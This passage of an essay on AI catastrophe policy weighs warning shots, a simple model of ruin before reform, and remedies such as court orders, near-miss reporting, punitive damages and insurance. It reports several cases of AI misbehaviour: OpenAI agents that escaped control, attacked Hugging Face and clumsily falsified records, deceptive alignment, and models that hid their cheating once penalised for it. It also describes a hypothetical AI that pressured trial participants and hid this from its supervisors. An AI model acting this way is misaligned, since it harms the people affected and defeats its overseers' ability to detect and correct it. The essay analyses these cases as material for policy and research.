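Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will make governments act in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear warning may never come. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Weaker systems may try to escape only occasionally, and often in artificial laboratory tests, which makes the attempts easy to dismiss. If each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, people may get used to them.

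Yudkowsky and Soares also think a disaster large enough to shock the public would probably come from a fairly weak system, and that people would draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon. AI companies might say that a smarter model would have detected the trick, or that the world needs more powerful AI to defend itself against pandemics. Either way, the disaster would speed up the work they want to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that politicians sometimes use a disaster to carry out a plan only loosely related to it, as the American government did when it invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government already wanted one.

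Soares had made part of this case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), largely on the evidence of COVID-19. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has also urged fellow campaigners not to count on a warning shot. She thinks people will recognise an event as a warning only if they already understand the danger.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug". That is too harsh a description of 2026, given the pauses in training and the bills in Congress that followed the Hugging Face attack. An optimist could add that earlier signs got little response because they did little harm. But the pauses were voluntary, and none of the bills has become law.

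Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects a larger disaster to have more effect. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian in early November 2026, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. In the disaster he imagines, AI agents, or people using them, attack the energy supply and cause a long failure of power grids or the world's financial system. "We could recover from it," he said, and he thought it would make world leaders other than Trump take notice.

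Later that month Hinton compared the Hugging Face attack to Three Mile Island in an interview with Channel 4 News, according to *Кръстникът на AI* on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. He also said there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, according to Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026). Hinton is therefore not an adaptive optimist, but he too is relying on a recoverable disaster happening before an irrecoverable one.

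Chernobyl is a mixed precedent for this hope. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty for reporting nuclear accidents. But Soviet officials at first mostly blamed the operators, and international experts did not fully acknowledge the reactor design's role until 1992. In Kahn's study, members of Congress were also unusually reluctant to support the bills that followed the accident. If a person directed the attack on the power supply, governments might reasonably respond by protecting the grid and hunting for the culprit. This would make another blackout less likely but would do little about AI systems that act on their own.

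Hinton would rather not wait for the blackout. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he wants companies to prove to an independent agency that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug companies must do with the Food and Drug Administration. He cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that releasing products first and suing the makers later is a mistake. But Congress built the American drug approval system largely in response to disasters. It required evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and evidence that drugs work in 1962, after thalidomide. Regulators can now stop a bad drug before anyone takes it, but only because the country survived the earlier disasters.

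### Harm without a single event

AI might also do irrecoverable damage without any event that people would recognise as a disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which are sudden and obvious, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, which build up through smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and people's trust in each other, until a shock that a healthier society could have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

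Such a process might produce no focusing event until it was too late. Investigators could also misread the final shock by blaming an immediate cause, such as a cyberattack, and overlooking the years of damage that had made the shock so destructive. By then the newspapers and courts that should have exposed the problem might be too weak to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, gradual harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter more than a robot takeover. They blame ordinary capitalism more than hostile attackers, unlike Kasirzadeh, and they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They want governments to protect the press, democracy and fair labour markets now, which would be useful no matter what AI turns out to do.

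History gives optimists some support. Britain passed its first effective law against long hours for children in textile mills in 1833, without waiting for one great accident. But the mills had been spreading for about half a century by then, and Parliament could still regulate them because they had not taken away its power. People could also see who employed the children, whereas it is much harder to show that an algorithm has made a country's politics worse.

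### An illustration of the odds

A simple calculation can show how much depends on the first few failures. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe because there is no set of similar past events to calculate them from and no precise model of the danger. The numbers here are therefore invented and only illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together.

Suppose each large AI failure has a probability p of being irrecoverable. If it is survivable, it leads to reform that works with probability r. If there is no reform, another large failure eventually follows with the same odds. Let x be the chance that ruin comes before reform. Ruin can come at once, with probability p, or people can survive without reforming and face the same chance again:

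x = p + (1 − p)(1 − r)x

Solving for x gives:

x = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

| Chance that each failure is irrecoverable (p) | Reform always follows (r = 1) | Reform follows one in five (r = 0.2) | Reform follows one in 20 (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 69% |

Even if each failure has only a 1 per cent chance of being irrecoverable, the total risk can still reach 17 per cent, because a society that rarely reforms will go through many failures. Responding better to survivable disasters therefore reduces the risk of an irrecoverable one. This supports the optimists' interest in strong institutions, but they also need a realistic value for r, the chance that a survivable failure leads to reform. The famous disasters can't be used to estimate it, since historians mostly chose them because reform followed.

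The calculation treats reform as permanent, which favours the optimist. American bank rules, for example, began to loosen within a decade of the crisis that produced them. The calculation also ignores reforms that governments make without a disaster, and in that respect it is too pessimistic.

The value of p depends partly on how large a failure must be before anyone pays attention. In many kinds of disaster, severity roughly follows a power law, which means that events at least ten times as large are always rarer by the same factor. If A is the loss that gets people's attention and R is the loss from which nobody can recover, the chance that a failure large enough to be noticed is also irrecoverable is:

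p = (A/R)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a failure must kill 1,000 people to get serious attention and a billion to be irrecoverable. Then p is one in a million if α is 1, one in 1,000 if α is 0.5, and one in 100 if α is about 0.33. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of conflict, found an exponent of about 0.5 for deaths in wars between countries. He and his colleagues found one of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, which would make p less than one in 100 million. Nobody knows whether AI failures would follow either pattern, so this method cannot produce a trustworthy estimate.

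It does show the danger of needing a bigger shock. If α is 0.5 and people ignore any failure that kills fewer than 100,000, p rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Larger disasters may also be more likely to produce reform, but even if r rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance of ruin before reform still goes from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. This is a reason for caution about hoping for an AI Chernobyl, because a failure large enough to persuade everyone is also more likely to be one we can't survive.

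Both formulas assume that the odds are the same for every failure, but AI systems are becoming more capable. If p starts at 1 per cent and doubles after every failure, and r is 0.2, the chance of ruin before reform is about 34 per cent instead of 5 per cent. If better defences halve p after every failure, the chance is less than 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences to keep up with AI's abilities, and Yudkowsky expects them to fall behind, so they would disagree about which calculation to use.

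The model does not work for a system that hides its faults. Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for an AI that behaves well during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Suppose 999 clumsy systems fail in public and people survive every time. A statistician would reasonably conclude that p is very small. But if the next system hides its fault until it is certain to prevail, its first visible failure is irrecoverable, and the 999 earlier failures did not help predict it. This problem differs from the anthropic shadow because the record is misleading even if nobody has died and nothing is missing from it.

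Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and for now the evidence partly supports them. The OpenAI agents tried to falsify their records, but did it badly enough that investigators noticed. If AI systems deceive people clumsily for a long time, researchers can study the problem while it is still survivable.

Developers could cut that period short by accident. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company that trained its models this way might see fewer incidents each year, but its managers would have trouble telling whether the models had become safer or only better at hiding what they did.

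## Proposals for acting before an AI disaster

A government that waits for AI to do serious harm may wait too long, so several proposals would let courts, regulators or insurers act when someone forecasts a disaster, when a model passes a certain size or ability, or when a small failure could easily have been a large one.

### A court order based on a forecast

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in losses. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

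Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

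This plan is attractive because a court could act before anyone dies. But the department would have to prove that a disaster was imminent. A judge could act on evidence that a model was helping a terrorist make a weapon that week, but would find it much harder to rule against a model that had behaved well in every test and might behave differently once it had more power.

In published accounts of the draft, the threshold also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths, 200 times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a disaster that unlikely isn't imminent.

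The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because although OpenAI's agents had evaded their developer's control, the department would also have needed to show that they might soon do more than $1 billion of damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent incidents came close to causing that much harm. OpenAI also took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible, so an evaluator who visited occasionally could easily have missed the attack.

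### Triggers based on size or ability

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require companies to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The company would hand over its code, training data and the model on request, but no one would have to forecast the damage the model could cause.

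Regulators can measure computing power fairly easily, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The Board of Trade's lifeboat table similarly became outdated because the Board did not revise it as shipbuilders built larger ships. Testing before public release would also do little about internal models, such as the one that led the July attack.

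Other plans call for action when a model has dangerous abilities. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls for Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, sets "yellow lines", at which a developer takes extra precautions, and "red lines", at which it may have to stop developing or releasing a model.

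These policies depend on honest testing, though not on a disaster or a forecast of one. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), companies' thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company afraid of falling behind has a strong reason to conclude that its model is just below the threshold.

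### Who gains when a company drafts the law?

If a disaster makes Congress want a law quickly, members will probably start with an existing draft. Anthropic's is one candidate. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' bill as rivals, and points out that Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself.

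Some of the draft's clauses would clearly help Anthropic. In June the government used export controls to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, officials who thought a model was dangerous would have to persuade a judge before they could act. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

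AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this arrangement a conflict of interest. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies rated far too many of them as safe.

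The draft still has merits. It would require testing, public reports and protection for whistleblowers from Anthropic and its largest competitors, but not from smaller companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading AI companies had gone, though he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would also protect companies from a politically motivated shutdown, which is a reasonable worry for Anthropic because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

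Overriding state laws is harder to defend if the federal law is weak. Anthropic wrote in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Legislators shouldn't dismiss a company's advice just because the company has something to gain. The shipping executive who warned Congress in 1913 about top-heavy steamers also had a commercial interest, and he was right to worry. But members of Congress need to compare the rival drafts before a crisis, while they have time to notice which provisions mainly protect whoever wrote them. An expiry clause would give them a second chance to notice.

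### Reporting near misses

A near miss gives regulators evidence from a real event before anyone has suffered much. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an AI incident for international coordination, issue an alert or discard it. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

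Some events escalate automatically, even if nobody is hurt. They include a model helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. The July attack would presumably have escalated at once, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

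Another criterion is whether a near miss revealed a fault that other systems may share. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 would have met this criterion, because Babcock & Wilcox had sold similar reactors to other companies. In one such near miss among the ten incidents, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which attackers could have used to do far more damage. The incident triggered an alert under Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

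Existing AI laws mostly require action only after harm occurs. In California, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Under the European Union's AI Act, too, an event must usually cause harm to count as an incident. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that make companies report near misses, although international aviation rules require investigations of near misses.

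Their criteria also combine small incidents with the same cause. For harms with no clear beginning or end, they suggest that regulators watch for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A regulator could establish a normal level and investigate if the figure rose. This would help with the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh worries about, but AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

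The weakest point is the first criterion, that AI helped to cause the incident. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An AI system that concealed its part in an incident could escape attention in the same way. The developer will usually see the danger first but has the least incentive to report it. Someone must also act on the reports, which Babcock & Wilcox failed to do after Davis-Besse.

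The test was also small, and the people who designed the criteria chose the incidents and judged the results. They recommend that a wider group repeat the test.

### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes extra, punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. An ordinary lawsuit makes a company pay for the harm it caused, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people, and after a worse one there might be no courts. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, it would lose nothing more from one ten times as large.

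In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 victims would receive an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages, as well as the $100,000.

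Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for courts to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the system was expected to cause. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and CP / CT is 1/100, so S is $20 million if the last fraction is 1.

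EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average EP for all the injuries. If EP is half of EA, the award falls to $10 million. Without this adjustment, a company might save money by preventing small, embarrassing failures while leaving the larger danger in place. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies could have a strong incentive to do this.

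The drug example treats the injuries as certain. If such a system had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring anyone, the company would pay $200 million on average for creating a $2 billion risk. The total award would have to be $20 billion to raise that average to $2 billion. But Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that liability insurance tends to stop at around $10 billion.

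Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the plan therefore needs warning shots to be much more common than catastrophes. If there were 1,000 warning shots for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the company responsible for each warning shot would have to pay $1 billion, which a large AI company could probably manage. If there were only ten, it would have to pay $100 billion. A system that hid its faults until nobody could stop it would produce no lawsuits. Weil sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear one may never come.

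American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI company. In the drug trial, punitive damages would also be 200 times the ordinary compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement for AI cases, but it could not remove a constitutional limit.

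The plan's main advantage is that officials don't have to know how to make AI safe. The company would have to work that out, and it knows more about its systems than Congress does. But a jury would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by enormous factors. Weil replies that a regulator would need a similar estimate and would have to make it before seeing how the system failed.

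### Insurers and inspectors

Punitive damages will not deter executives who are confident that their systems are harmless. Weil therefore proposes requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, an idea also included in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). A company could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the company had enough money to cover itself. Insurers are usually more cautious than technology founders, and they would charge for the risk before anything went wrong.

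Insurance can also make people more careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Insurers can inspect customers, charge more for dangerous behaviour, refuse to pay for gross negligence and fund safety research. But they have also underpriced policies to win customers, accepted paperwork in place of real precautions, and even encouraged customers to hide information.

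Trout concludes that insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already have some power to punish a bad product. He recommends a law requiring the few largest AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would like one specialised insurer to cover them all, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that only it owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not pay for the research.

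Even a well-designed insurer has limited reason to care about losses above its maximum payout. If it owes at most $10 billion, a $10 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $10 billion one. It would also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base its premiums on. A developer that expected a government bailout might not worry much about the limit on its policy.

Some people want AI companies to set up an inspection body like INPO, which American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island. Specialists from one company would examine another's tests, security and handling of warnings, grade it privately, and share lessons from near misses. A mutual insurer could charge companies with poor grades more.

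AI companies have some of the same motives that nuclear companies had. Trout notes that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. But unlike regional electricity monopolies, AI companies compete for the same customers, and they would be revealing secrets to their rivals. Competition law could also restrict what they share. Above all, they would have to cooperate before a frightening accident and without a regulator like the NRC to back the inspectors.

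### Preparing to use the window

Governments can also plan how to respond to an emergency. They usually rank threats by likelihood and damage, then plan for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts disagree so much about what will happen. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a disease that spread from people without symptoms.

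One proposal is to start by identifying the capabilities a government would need. Planners write scenarios for each of four threats: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, and AI that gives a small group too much power. The scenarios vary in features such as whether someone caused the harm on purpose. The planners then ask whether each capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

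Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers' owner to switch them off. They can do this without knowing how likely the scenario is. Variety among the scenarios matters. In an earlier American planning exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism and away from other threats.

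In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities it had identified. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of a biological attack or a cyberattack, but were much less ready for loss of control or a concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could ruin the response. The researchers present the results only as an illustration, because they made the ratings themselves and at most two people rated each capability.

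A plan is also useless if nobody has the legal power or the staff to carry it out. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation now while building their ability to regulate later. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, describes this in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Governments would set up the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need in a crisis. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* page, this will take years, so governments can't put it off until the most powerful systems exist. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait for unmistakable risks, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

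The 2008 bank rescue supports this argument, because the Fed could act within days using powers that were decades old. But officials must also choose to use their powers. American officials could have paused gain-of-function research again in 2020 and did not. Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as a way to regulate advanced AI "when and if" it arrives, so the strategy still requires somebody to recognise the danger in time. If the first clear sign of danger is an irrecoverable failure, the new institutions will have had no chance to help.

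### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" government intervention in AI. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens companies for what other people might do with their tools, or relies on emergency powers instead of normal legislation. They want a stronger justification for such measures but don't rule them out.

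They first object to the effort that limiting the spread of AI would require. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military action. Those limits could be enforced because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar obstacle for AI. Researchers know the main methods, and competitors can match the best models within months. Some companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

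A restriction on the leading companies would gain only a few months. To gain more time, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control where researchers could work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of intervention to say where they would stop, because each improvement in AI will create pressure for further controls. Later technologies will raise the same problem, so a temporary measure could permanently expand government power.

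They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it feared would help criminals. The government limited exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online shopping and banking.

They also consider restrictions brittle, because they depend on a single barrier. If somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train a model, the barrier could fail everywhere at once. The damage would be greater if the government had relied on it and neglected other defences.

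Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. When computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired faults faster and rewarded people who reported them. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that find software faults far faster than people can. These programs have greatly helped defenders, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Schools, hospitals and power companies now need help using AI tools to defend themselves in a similar way. Governments could also make biological attacks harder, whether or not the attacker used AI, by requiring better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

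They admit that the change will be painful and that limiting access to advanced models might help briefly. They also admit that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, none of which the American government is good at providing. They suspect that extraordinary measures are tempting partly because a president acting alone can order them.

### What resilience can't repair

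The objection is strongest against licensing and bans, and much weaker against most of the other proposals. Near-miss reports and crisis plans are forms of resilience, and Weil's damages apply only after somebody has been hurt. Anthropic's draft would restrict a model before it did harm, but only under an act of Congress and with a judge's approval.

Kapoor and Narayanan also write mainly about people who misuse AI. They think it is unfair to restrict a company because a criminal might use its product. But no criminal directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had built them and failed to contain them, so a rule restricting OpenAI in that situation would apply to the company responsible.

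A more basic reply is that people can recover from a disaster only if it leaves them able to. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody can bring back a dead population or switch off a system that defeats every attempt to stop it. Money spent on recovery would be useless in the worst disasters.

This doesn't defeat the whole argument for resilience, because some of the measures prevent disasters. DNA screening can stop an attack before it starts, and a power grid that an AI system can't break into may turn an irrecoverable failure into a survivable one. These measures make an irrecoverable failure less likely, but nobody can show that they rule it out, so there is still a case for restricting the few systems that might overwhelm every defence.

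Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to find and repair weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for testing models before release. A delay that short would help much less if nobody knew how to make the system safe. A restriction would then have to last for years and cover many countries, and they warn about restrictions that burdensome.

Supporters of restrictions can also point out that governments can lift a mistaken rule, as they did with encryption, but cannot undo an irrecoverable failure. But governments do not always give up new powers. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. Mengesha and colleagues count concentrated power among the gravest threats from AI, and a government that permanently controlled who could build AI might be impossible to remove. Whether a restriction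 is worth that risk depends partly on who can challenge it and when it expires.
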